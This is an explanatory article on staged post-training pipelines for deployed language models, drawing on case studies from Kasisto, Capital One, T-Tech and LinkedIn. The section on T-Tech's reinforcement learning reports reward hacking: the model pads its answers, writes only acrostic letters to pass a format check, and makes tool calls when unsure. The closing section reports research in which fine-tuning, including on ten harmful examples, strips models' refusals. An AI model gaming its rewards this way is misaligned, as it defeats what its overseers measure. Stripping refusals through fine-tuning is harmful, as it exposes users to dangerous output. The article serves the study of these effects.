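# Staged post-training pipelines for deployed language models and the safety of the models they produce

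## What is a staged post-training pipeline?

A staged post-training pipeline is a series of training and conversion steps that turns an existing language model into the one a company serves to its users. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Its predictions are determined by its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Pre-training sets the weights by training the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of general text, and post-training is all the training and conversion that follows. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, and a pipeline produces a series of checkpoints, each made from the one before.

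Few companies pre-train a model themselves. Most download one whose developer has published the weights (an open-weight model), and the developer has usually post-trained it once already. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft fine-tuned its Phi-4 model on about 8 billion tokens of mathematics, code, conversation and safety data, then ran two further rounds of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The downloaded model has therefore already been trained to behave safely, for example to decline to explain how to build a weapon and to avoid biased answers. The company that downloads it rarely has the data used for that training.

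### Why companies adapt a model of their own

The alternative is to send every request over the internet to a large commercial model, which some organisations are not allowed to do. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the technology company T-Tech had to host its own models because of data-residency rules, which restrict where a company may keep and process its data. Thomson Reuters argues more broadly in a technical report that continued training of open-weight models lets an institution build and govern its own AI instead of depending on a few heavily funded developers.

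Cost and speed matter at least as much. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that the New York firm Kasisto adapted to answer bank customers' questions. The paper reports that the model responds three to five times faster than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the cost, and that training it cost $1,800. Delays add up when one request triggers several model calls. To reduce them, *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) replaced a 70-billion-parameter model at Capital One with a much smaller one, which cut the 90th-percentile response time from 3.92 to 0.92 seconds.

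A narrow task also doesn't need as large a model. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) describes a production system in which a tuned 8-billion-parameter model extracts merchant names from garbled bank-transaction strings with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and incorrect names) of 96.95%. Even that model was too slow and expensive for its operators, so they tested versions as small as 270 million parameters.

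### From download to tuned model

Kasisto's model is a good guide because its makers have published the sequence of steps, though its pipeline lacks the preference step that many others include. A full pipeline, in outline, runs as follows.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Open-weight candidates | A checkpoint with its developer's safety training |
| Domain adaptation | That checkpoint, plus the field's texts and example answers | A checkpoint that handles the field's language and tasks |
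| Preference optimization | The adapted checkpoint, plus pairs of better and worse answers | A checkpoint that favours the better kind of answer |
| Compression | The tuned checkpoint, often with sample texts for calibration | A smaller or faster version |
| Release | The compressed checkpoint and its test results | The model that users reach |
| Later updates | The released checkpoint, plus new data or a stronger model to learn from | A replacement checkpoint |

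Kasisto considered Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 before choosing the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, which it then adapted in two rounds. The first used 60,354 examples, each with a question, supporting documents and an answer that cites them, drawn from an open dataset and US company filings. The second used 38,294 examples closer to the real work, including proprietary banking conversations.

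Training of this kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, describes masking the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. The loss also has no term for prompts outside the training set, which is important for safety. If the banking data contain no requests for help with fraud, the loss is the same whether or not the model still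 declines such requests.

Kasisto trained its model to answer "I don't know" when the documents lack the answer, using 17,795 examples of such cases. On a test of 258 banking questions, the model gave such replies 12.0% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original Gemma. Katerenchuk and colleagues call this refusal, but in safety work the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

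Domain adaptation can also start by continuing pre-training on raw text from the field's own documents, without questions and answers. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (2025) did this with a 3-billion-parameter model for the car industry. It updated every weight in the model, training for about 118 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on raw text and another 47 on SFT.

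Kasisto used the cheaper method of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. If $W$ is one of the network's weight matrices, LoRA learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

in its place (up to a constant scale factor). Take a $W$ of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with 16.8 million entries. With $B$ 32 columns wide and $A$ 32 rows high, the two hold 262,144 entries between them, or 1.6% as many. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of car advertisements, LoRA trained 30.5 million parameters, 0.8% of a 4-billion-parameter model. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) reports about five hours on a single graphics processor for a debt-collection model of 9 billion parameters, and the trained additions fit in a 205 MB file.

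Fixing the original weights does not fix the model's behaviour, because the network computes with $W'$. Companies also often merge the product $BA$ into $W$ before continuing, after which the served model no longer contains the original matrix as a separate part.

### Preference optimization

SFT shows the model good answers but never a bad one to avoid. Preference optimization supplies both. In its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), each prompt $x$ comes with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and training compares the model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy from the start of the stage. The loss for one pair is

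$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the frozen copy. At the start the two models agree, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

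The older approach trains a second model to score answers, then improves the language model by reinforcement learning on those scores. Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that DPO needs neither the scoring model nor freshly generated answers. Reinforcement learning is still common, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main components of current post-training.

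DPO uses a frozen copy of the model to limit how far training moves it. In a staged pipeline, that copy is typically the checkpoint SFT has just produced, as it is at Capital One, rather than the model the original developer tested. If SFT has already weakened some refusals, DPO keeps the model close to that weakened version.

### Compression

The tuned model may still be too big to serve cheaply. Quantization uses fewer bits to store each of its weights, and sometimes each of its activations (the intermediate values the network computes while handling a request). A weight usually takes 16 or 32 bits, and *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) gives 8, 4 and even 2 as the usual targets.

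Four bits can represent 16 values. Suppose those values lie 0.1 apart, from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 falls between 0.2 and 0.3, so the quantizer stores it as 0.2, an error of 0.034. Rounding changes nearly every weight, though by no more than 0.05 for weights within the range, and the errors carry from layer to layer. Kasisto stored its model's weights in 4 bits and kept activations at 16 bits, which shrank the model from 24 GB to 8.4 GB and let it run on a single graphics processor.

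Pruning removes parts of the network. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which deletes the individual weights that seem to matter least, from structured pruning, which removes whole units such as layers or attention heads (the components that relate words in a text to one another). Engineers often fine-tune a pruned model to recover lost accuracy, so the compression step can include further training.

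### Distillation and later updates

A third way to get a smaller model is to train one. In knowledge distillation a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. When the student sees only the teacher's finished text, the training is SFT with the teacher as author. Probabilities carry more information, because they show how strongly the teacher leaned towards each token it might have written. The usual training target is then the forward KL divergence from teacher $P_T$ to student $P_S$,

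$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{y} P_T(y)\,\log\frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the student gives too little probability to what the teacher favours.

Consider a single harmful request and only two possible outcomes, refusing and complying. The teacher refuses with probability 0.9 and the student with 0.6. The divergence is

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

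nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The direction matters: with teacher and student swapped, the same gap comes to 0.311. So does the averaging. If one training prompt in a thousand is harmful, a student that complies four times as often as its teacher on those prompts adds only about 0.0002 nats to the average over all prompts, and an engineer watching that average would be unlikely to notice.

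A team can run the teacher once and save its probabilities for many students, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls offline distillation. Alternatively, the teacher can run alongside the student. In on-policy distillation, for example, the teacher guides the student on text that the student generates. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this method to low-bit models.

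Distillation can take place at different points in training. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) used it during pre-training to derive smaller models in the open Apertus family from one with 8 billion parameters. *YouZhi* (2026) rebuilt the internal structure of a financial model to serve more users at once, then used distillation with forward KL to recover the original model's general abilities. Cases like *YouZhi* support the view in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that distillation is as much a way to carry behaviour from one stage or model to the next as a form of compression.

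Before a checkpoint moves on, a company may require it to pass a release gate, a test with a threshold set in advance. Kasisto's model was released to more than 40 financial institutions. A staged pipeline can also be used after release, because facts and products change. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that retraining a large model from scratch costs far too much to do often. Companies instead update the model they have, sometimes through continuous online distillation, in which a stronger teacher is distilled into the model on new requests it receives in use. T-Tech's model is cheap enough to update in every production cycle.

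### Two senses of "alignment"

The word "alignment" has two meanings throughout this literature. Chen and colleagues use it for the last of three training stages, after pre-training and fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on human preferences. It also means that the finished model behaves as its developers trained it to, refusing dangerous requests, answering honestly and following the operator's rules.

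Putting a model through an alignment stage does not guarantee that it will be aligned. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style among the aims of preference training. A company that wants a brisker tone can use preference pairs that differ only in style, so its model goes through an "alignment stage" that contains no harmful requests. Türkoğlu adds that even a good match with human preferences does not establish that a model is truthful or safe. Later training can also weaken a model's alignment. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which training on a series of new tasks eroded "safety alignment", using the term for a property of the model rather than a training stage.

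### The tested weights and the served weights

Hou and colleagues observe that companies revise deployed models in successive versions, and that each round may undo some of what earlier rounds achieved. This is the central difficulty with staged pipelines, because users receive different weights from the ones that were tested for safety. For example, any tests Google ran on Gemma 3 apply to the weights it published. Kasisto fine-tuned those weights twice and then rounded them to 4 bits, so a bank's customers use the fourth set of weights in the chain.

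Kasisto also tested its own versions for answer quality, "I don't know" replies and speed, and found that the 4-bit model kept over 99% of the citation quality it had before quantization. These are sensible tests for a bank, but they don't show whether the 4-bit model still declines harmful requests that the original Gemma declined. It may well do so, since a change in the weights need not change any particular answer. Finding out requires testing the 4-bit model itself on those requests, and testing again after the next update.

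## What does each stage contribute?

Two company preprints from 2026 are detailed enough to show what each stage of a pipeline adds. Dashore and colleagues built an assistant for car buyers at Capital One from Meta's open-weight, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Tsymboi and colleagues built a general-purpose model at T-Tech from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Six months after rollout, it was handling 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications, half of all traffic on the company's platform. Both teams report on their own products, mostly using tests they made themselves.

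| | Capital One | T-Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3-32B |
| Before fine-tuning | Extra layers, then continued pre-training on about 5 trillion tokens | A tokenizer better suited to Russian |
| SFT | 495,772 examples from a 70-billion-parameter teacher, corrected by a judge model | One mixture covering all target skills |
| After SFT | DPO on 10,000 answer pairs | Three separate reinforcement-learning runs, then weight merging |
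| Serving | Draft model and 8-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |

Capital One's assistant consists of five agents, all of which are the same model called with different instructions and tools. The Understander works out what the customer wants, the Planner drafts the steps, the Evaluator checks them, the Executor runs them and the Explainer reports back. The team measured its training stages with two tests. One scored the separate agents on 8,848 data points from 1,424 simulated conversations. The other ran the whole system through 120 ten-turn scenarios in which the task changes partway through.

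### Extra layers and extra text

Capital One began by making the model bigger. A language model is a stack of similar units called transformer blocks, and the team inserted a new block after every four existing ones, which brought the total to about 10 billion parameters. This is block expansion. Each block adds its result to whatever it receives,

$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \text{Block}(h_{\text{in}}),$$

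so a new block that outputs zero passes its input through unchanged. At this point the enlarged model gives exactly the same answers as the Llama that Meta released, and any safety result for that Llama still holds.

Dashore and colleagues write that they set the new blocks' attention and feed-forward weights to zero. Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a similar step at China Telecom in more detail in *Ruyi2 Technical Report*. They zero only the last matrix in each half of a block and give the others random values. If every matrix were zero, the block could never learn, because the gradient for each matrix contains another of the block's matrices as a factor, and that factor would also be zero.

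The model stops being equivalent to Llama as soon as training starts. Capital One continued pre-training on a mixture of car-related and public text, using 2,048 graphics processors, and took two precautions against forgetting. First, the team put a short relevant context before each document and left that context out of the loss. It had noticed that the loss is highest at the beginning of each document, where the model has little context, and reasoned that this reflects missing context more than missing knowledge. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.05, the gradient on that token's score is −0.95, compared with −0.4 at a probability of 0.6, so the openings of documents cause large and rather uninformative updates. Second, the team merged the trained weights with the original ones after each stage.

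Even so, the checkpoint from continued pre-training failed nearly all of the 120 scenarios. Dashore and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction-following, which is surprising because they started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Continued pre-training may have weakened that ability, or the 8-billion-parameter model may never have had enough of it for a five-agent system. If the training was responsible, it could also weaken safety, because developers usually teach a model to refuse and to follow instructions in the same round of post-training, and training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text does nothing to preserve either.

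### Learning from a teacher

Supervised fine-tuning recovered much of what was missing. Capital One had no large collection of ideal conversations, so it generated one. It gave a simulated customer a goal, a topic, the vehicle inventory and an invented profile, and had the customer talk to the existing assistant, which ran on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The team recorded every prompt and output inside the system, so 7,172 conversations produced almost half a million training examples. A judge model then rewrote the teacher's responses to follow the instructions more closely, and the student learned from the rewritten versions.

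The quality of the corrections depends on the judge, which Dashore and colleagues describe inconsistently. They define it as a much larger and more capable model than the teacher, but in their limitations section they describe a single model acting as both. If one model fills both roles, the judge would share the teacher's blind spots. They acknowledge that biases and reasoning gaps in these models pass to the student.

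The team also tried updating all the weights instead of using LoRA. The two methods performed about equally at first, but the fully fine-tuned model had overfitted to the exact prompts in its training data and performed poorly when those prompts changed. Product teams often change prompts to add tools or alter business rules. Developers also commonly use system prompts to tell a deployed model what it must not do, so a model that adapts poorly to new prompts is harder to correct after release.

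T-Tech compared fine-tuning one model on everything with fine-tuning separate models on separate skills, and the choice made little difference at this stage. The model trained on the full mixture scored 66.00 on T-Tech's in-house chat benchmark, against 62.18 for a model trained on general data alone, and came within about a point of the specialists on tool use. T-Tech kept the single mixture because it was simpler.

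Both companies' students learned from a teacher's finished text. LinkedIn's engineers compared text-style training with training on the teacher's probabilities. In *Efficient AI in Practice*, Behdin, Dai and colleagues (2025) started from an internal model with more than 100 billion parameters that predicts how a member will respond to a post or other item. It was too slow to run live, so they trained students of 8 and 3 billion parameters. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. With SFT on the recorded outcomes, AUC fell by 0.62% for the larger student and 1.21% for the smaller. When the forward KL divergence from the teacher made up 90% of the loss, the drops shrank to 0.06% and 0.15%.

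### Comparisons and rewards

After SFT, Capital One's student still made mistakes in complicated cases, so the team built 10,000 preference pairs. In 9,000 of them, the judge's correction was the preferred answer and the teacher's original was the rejected one. Engineers wrote the other 1,000 by hand, focusing on errors in business logic that the judge tended to miss. After DPO on these pairs, the student passed all 120 scenarios and did better than its 70-billion-parameter teacher at planning and at understanding customers. The pairs concentrated on the teacher's errors, which may explain how a much smaller model outperformed it.

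T-Tech also tried DPO but gave it up. In trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO raised scores but lengthened the average answer from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. On instruction-following data, it made answers about one and a half times as long without improving them. DPO's contribution apparently depends a good deal on how the two answers in each pair differ. Capital One's pairs isolated specific errors, whereas preferences over general answers can easily reward longer ones.

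T-Tech used reinforcement learning instead, in a form called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, eight in this case, and a reward function scores them. The method then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

If two of the eight answers receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, those two have $A = +1.73$ and the other six have $A = -0.58$. Training makes answers with positive $A$ more likely and those with negative $A$ less likely, while a KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting checkpoint.

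Tsymboi and colleagues at T-Tech chose what to reward by examining production errors. Three annotators labelled 2,500 responses by their main failure, which in 37.9% of cases was breaking an instruction or a required format. A separate review of requests that involve tools, about 12% of traffic, found that the model often got the details of a call wrong when the material was in Russian. The team therefore trained three experts from the shared SFT checkpoint, one each for general quality, instruction-following and function calling (producing a correctly formed request to another program). They tested each expert on all the skills, and the last row shows the results for the final model, which combines the three experts.

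| Checkpoint | Russian chat | In-house chat | Instructions (Russian) | Function calling (English) | Function calling (Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SFT | 92.45 | 66.00 | 0.787 | 68.59 | 58.18 |
| General expert | 95.26 | 70.73 | 0.773 | 68.50 | 55.59 |
| Instruction expert | 94.88 | 64.34 | 0.827 | 68.19 | 59.78 |
| Function-calling expert | 92.14 | 62.69 | 0.784 | 72.25 | 66.73 |
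| Merged model | 93.87 | 69.57 | 0.799 | 72.27 | 65.96 |

Each expert's large gains are mostly in the skill it was trained on. Tsymboi and colleagues describe the other skills as largely unaffected, which slightly understates the losses. The function-calling expert lost 3.3 points on in-house chat, and the general expert lost 2.6 points on Russian function calling. No expert was rewarded for refusing harmful requests, and the table doesn't report results for that skill.

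### How the model gamed its rewards

Training on each of the three rewards led to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to raise its score without doing what the designers wanted.

The general expert was trained with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, so the language model began adding its own questions and answering them. T-Tech reduced the reward for answers that were long compared with those of a much larger Qwen3 model. It also made the KL penalty ten times stronger, because with a weak penalty the team's benchmark scores stagnated while the reward kept rising. After these changes, answers in the 8-billion-parameter trials averaged 1,220 tokens, shorter than before the preference stage, and quality was slightly higher than with DPO.

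For instruction-following, small programs checked whether an answer met a stated condition. One test prompt asked how many people in a sample of 250 would be expected to have allergies, and required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The model wrote only those seven letters, one per line, and the program accepted the answer. To fix this, T-Tech had the reward model assess every answer that passed the check. An answer gained a point if it beat the average quality of eight answers from the larger Qwen3 model, and otherwise lost half a point.

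The function-calling reward gave each response full reward or none. When the correct response was a tool call, the model had to match it exactly, but when the correct response was text, any reply without a call earned the reward. The model learned to make a call in uncertain cases. This time Tsymboi and colleagues changed the data instead of the reward. They took existing examples, removed the tool that was needed and wrote a reply declining the task. They call these replies refusals, though the replies have nothing to do with harm. The model's score on a test of recognizing when no available tool fits rose from 78.3 to 88.5.

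T-Tech caught these problems because its engineers were watching the right quantities, such as answer length and the rate of unnecessary calls.

### Merging weights

T-Tech now had three experts and wanted one model. It combined their weights by spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. If $a$ and $b$ are two sets of weights treated as long lists of numbers, and $\Omega$ is the angle between them, then

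$$\text{SLERP}(a,b;t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,a + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,b,$$

where $t$ sets the mixture. The formula follows an arc from $a$ to $b$ instead of a straight line. With two perpendicular vectors of length 1, ordinary averaging gives a vector of length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc still has length 1.

SLERP combines two models at a time, so the order matters. T-Tech got the best results by merging the instruction and function-calling experts first and then adding the general expert. The other two orders scored three to four points lower on in-house chat. The team found the order and the mixing coefficients by trial and error, and offers no rule for choosing them with a different set of experts.

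The merged model kept all of the function-calling gain in English and about nine tenths of it in Russian. It kept three quarters of the gain on in-house chat, but only about three tenths of the gain in instruction-following. Training one model on all three rewards at once was also a compromise, since that model did slightly better on chat but fell to 0.770 on instruction-following and 60.88 on Russian function calling. A joint run that started from the general expert roughly matched the merge, but used 1.7 times the training budget of the other runs. The main advantage of merging is that engineers can add a skill by training one more expert and searching for new coefficients.

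Merging complicates testing because the merged weights are another checkpoint. T-Tech picked its coefficients by benchmark scores, so it could not have distinguished two mixtures that scored the same but refused harmful requests at different rates. Capital One's merges might be better for safety because they pull the model back towards the original Llama, but Dashore and colleagues do not report testing that.

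### Serving the model faster

Capital One cut response time mostly by replacing the teacher model with a smaller student model, and two further steps accounted for the rest of the reduction. Dashore and colleagues measured the steps both separately and together.

| Configuration | 90th-percentile latency | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter teacher | 3.92 s | 1.46 |
| Tuned student, 16-bit | 1.69 s | 3.40 |
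| Student with 8-bit quantization | 1.60 s | 3.66 |
| Student with a draft model | 0.96 s | 6.07 |
| Student with both | 0.92 s | 6.54 |

The draft model makes speculative decoding possible. A language model normally runs once for every token it writes, but with speculative decoding, a much smaller draft model proposes several tokens and the main model (the target) checks them all in one run. Capital One's draft model has 250 million parameters and uses the target's internal values to predict tokens.

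What makes the method attractive for safety is that it can leave the target's behaviour exactly as it was. Let $p$ be the target's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the draft model's. The draft model proposes a token $x$, and the system accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

If it rejects the token, it samples a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(p - q, 0)$, so the replacement is always a token that the draft model proposes too rarely.

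Suppose the next token decides whether the model refuses a harmful request. The target model refuses with probability 0.9 and the draft model with probability 0.6. The system accepts every refusal the draft model proposes, which accounts for 0.6 of all cases. The draft model proposes complying in the other 0.4, and the system accepts a quarter of those proposals ($0.1/0.4 = 0.25$), so it complies in 0.1 of all cases. In the remaining 0.3, it rejects the proposal and substitutes a refusal, the only alternative. The system therefore refuses with probability $0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9$, the same as the target.

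The same argument works for any token $y$. The system proposes and accepts it with probability $\min(p(y), q(y))$. As the proof in *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) sets out, the total probability of a rejection is exactly the sum by which the replacement step divides, so replacements contribute $p(y) - \min(p(y), q(y))$, and

$$\Pr[y] = \min(p(y), q(y)) + p(y) - \min(p(y), q(y)) = p(y).$$

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias published the original proof that speculative decoding preserves the target model's output distribution in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), and *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends it from single tokens to whole answers. The result holds for any valid draft distribution, as *LoopSpec* (2026) points out. A draft model with no safety training would slow the system, because the target would reject more of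 its proposals, but it would not make harmful answers more common.

Capital One's results show how the draft model's quality affects speed. A draft model trained on public conversations made the student 1.19 times as fast. Training it on simulated car-retail conversations instead gave a speedup of 1.37 times, and training it on both gave 1.46. When the draft model generated a single continuation instead of a tree of alternatives, the speedup rose to 1.78. The team has to retrain the draft model whenever prompts or business rules change, because its predictions become less accurate.

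The guarantee holds only under the exact acceptance rule. Some newer methods, covered in *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), relax that rule to gain more speed, so the output no longer has to follow the target's distribution. An operator who relies on the guarantee therefore needs to know which rule the serving software uses. The guarantee also applies only to the target as served. If the operator has quantized the target, speculative decoding reproduces the quantized model, including any damage from rounding.

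Quantization has no such guarantee because it changes $p$ itself, and nothing in the process compares the result with the original model and corrects it. Suppose a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.52 and the first word of a compliant answer 0.48. Before the model converts their scores to probabilities, the scores differ by only 0.08. If rounding errors shift that difference by 0.1 toward compliance, the compliant opening becomes slightly more likely, and a system that always picks the most likely token will begin to comply.

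Capital One used FP8, a format that stores weights and activations as 8-bit floating-point numbers. Before serving the model, the team ran calibration texts through it to find the range of values that each part of the network produces. Values outside that range get clipped to its limits, so the choice of texts matters. The team compared public texts, simulated car-retail texts and a mixture of the two. Public texts led to the least clipping when samples were shorter than 128 tokens, but the mixture was best from 256 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, clipping was 6.1 times less frequent with the mixture than with the public texts, and 1.4 times less frequent than with the car-retail texts. Capital One chose the mixture because its real prompts often exceed 1,000 tokens.

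With that calibration, the Planner got slightly worse, and the full system still passed all 120 scenarios. The perfect score is weak evidence that quantization did no harm, because the student had also scored 100% before it. The test could therefore detect only a fairly obvious decline, and passing all 120 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. Once the draft model was in place, FP8 saved only another 0.04 seconds and raised throughput by about 8%. Among other benefits, FP8 halves the memory needed for the stored values of earlier tokens, but nearly all of the speed-up after training came from the draft model, which can leave answers unchanged. T-Tech also serves its model in FP8 and publishes no comparison with the unquantized version.

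LinkedIn went further and removed parts of the network. Behdin and colleagues cut an 8-billion-parameter student to 6.4 billion by deleting a fifth of the units in its feed-forward layers, then retrained it. Its AUC was 0.47% below the unpruned student's when retrained with SFT and 0.06% below when retrained with distillation. Removing half the attention heads from a smaller student lowered AUC by 1.07%, and another round of distillation recovered all of the loss. The choice of calibration texts also mattered here, as a few hundred examples from the target task preserved accuracy better than 4,096 samples of general web text. All these figures measure how well the model ranks items for LinkedIn members, on the same kind of data used to retrain it.

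### What the companies tested

T-Tech took unusual care in sampling prompts for its quality benchmark. Many of its 200 applications send the same prompt repeatedly with small changes, so a random sample of traffic contains many near-duplicates. Sampling for maximum variety over-represents rare and odd requests. To avoid both problems, the team masked the parts of each prompt that vary, such as numbers and identifiers, grouped prompts that shared a template, and sampled each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests thus gets ten times as many places in the benchmark as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many.

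A language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the answers, and the team checked its verdicts against those of human experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. When the judge simply picked the better of two answers for every kind of task, kappa was 0.62. If both raters chose each side half the time, that would mean agreeing on 81% of cases.

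The team then adapted the method to each type of task. For classification and information extraction, which make up about 63% of traffic, the judge compared answers with a reference that annotators had checked. For summaries and other open-ended writing, it used a list of criteria written for each request. Average kappa rose to 0.85, equivalent to 92.5% agreement in the same simple case. Tsymboi and colleagues note that checking an answer against a reference is a different task from choosing between two answers. It is also easier, which explains some of the increase. On open-ended tasks, where the judge still chose between two answers, kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.72. The choice of judge model also affects the scores. T-Tech's model came first under all four judges that the team tried, but it led by almost three points under DeepSeek-V3 and by less than one under each of the others.

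Neither company reports testing its model on harmful requests, or running any other safety benchmark, after any stage, though they may have run such tests privately. T-Tech's model serves the company's own applications, which probably receive few harmful requests, so a benchmark drawn from that traffic can't substitute for a safety test. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would probably not appear in a random sample of 2,500, but it would occur 11,600 times a month at 116 million monthly requests.

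Capital One's public-facing assistant includes an Evaluator, which Dashore and colleagues call a safety guardrail. It checks the Planner's proposed steps for safety and logic violations, using both fixed rules and the language model. The Evaluator runs on the same weights as the Planner, so any training or compression step that makes the Planner more likely to propose bad steps may also make the Evaluator less likely to catch them. To save time, the system skips the model-based check when a plan is simple.

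## How do fine-tuning and distillation weaken safety behaviour?

Further training can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests even when the training data contain nothing harmful. This is the main reason a company can't assume its adapted model is as safe as the one it downloaded. Researchers have reported the effect since 2023, mostly in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and still disagree about its cause.

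### Harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, a somewhat stricter measure than ASR.

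| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Each run made a single pass through the data. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety behaviour more, while extra passes did not reliably do so. Safety behaviour declined more consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so an overall average can hide a large change in one category.

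Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data weakens safety far more than fine-tuning on a benign dataset such as Alpaca. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. A company can screen its data for harmful examples, but such a screen would not flag Alpaca.

Some newer models are no more robust. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) updated every weight of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 training steps. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The training was rather aggressive, with a learning rate two and a half times Qi and colleagues' default for Llama. It also reduced general ability, though less than safety, cutting Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 68.6 to 55.0.

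LoRA did much less damage. With the same 100 examples, Llama's ASR ended at 2.4% and its knowledge score hardly moved. With 5,000 examples, though, ASR reached 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. LoRA's effect seems to vary a good deal with the model, data and test. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports only 3.07% harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after LoRA training on clean Alpaca data, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two models after LoRA training on school mathematics problems.

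Guo and colleagues also tried to strengthen Llama's refusals before fine-tuning. Training it on 256 more refusal examples lowered its attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, but the same fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7%, higher than without the extra training. With about 10,000 refusal examples, ASR still rose to 59.6%. An ASR of 0% before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how well the refusals will survive it.

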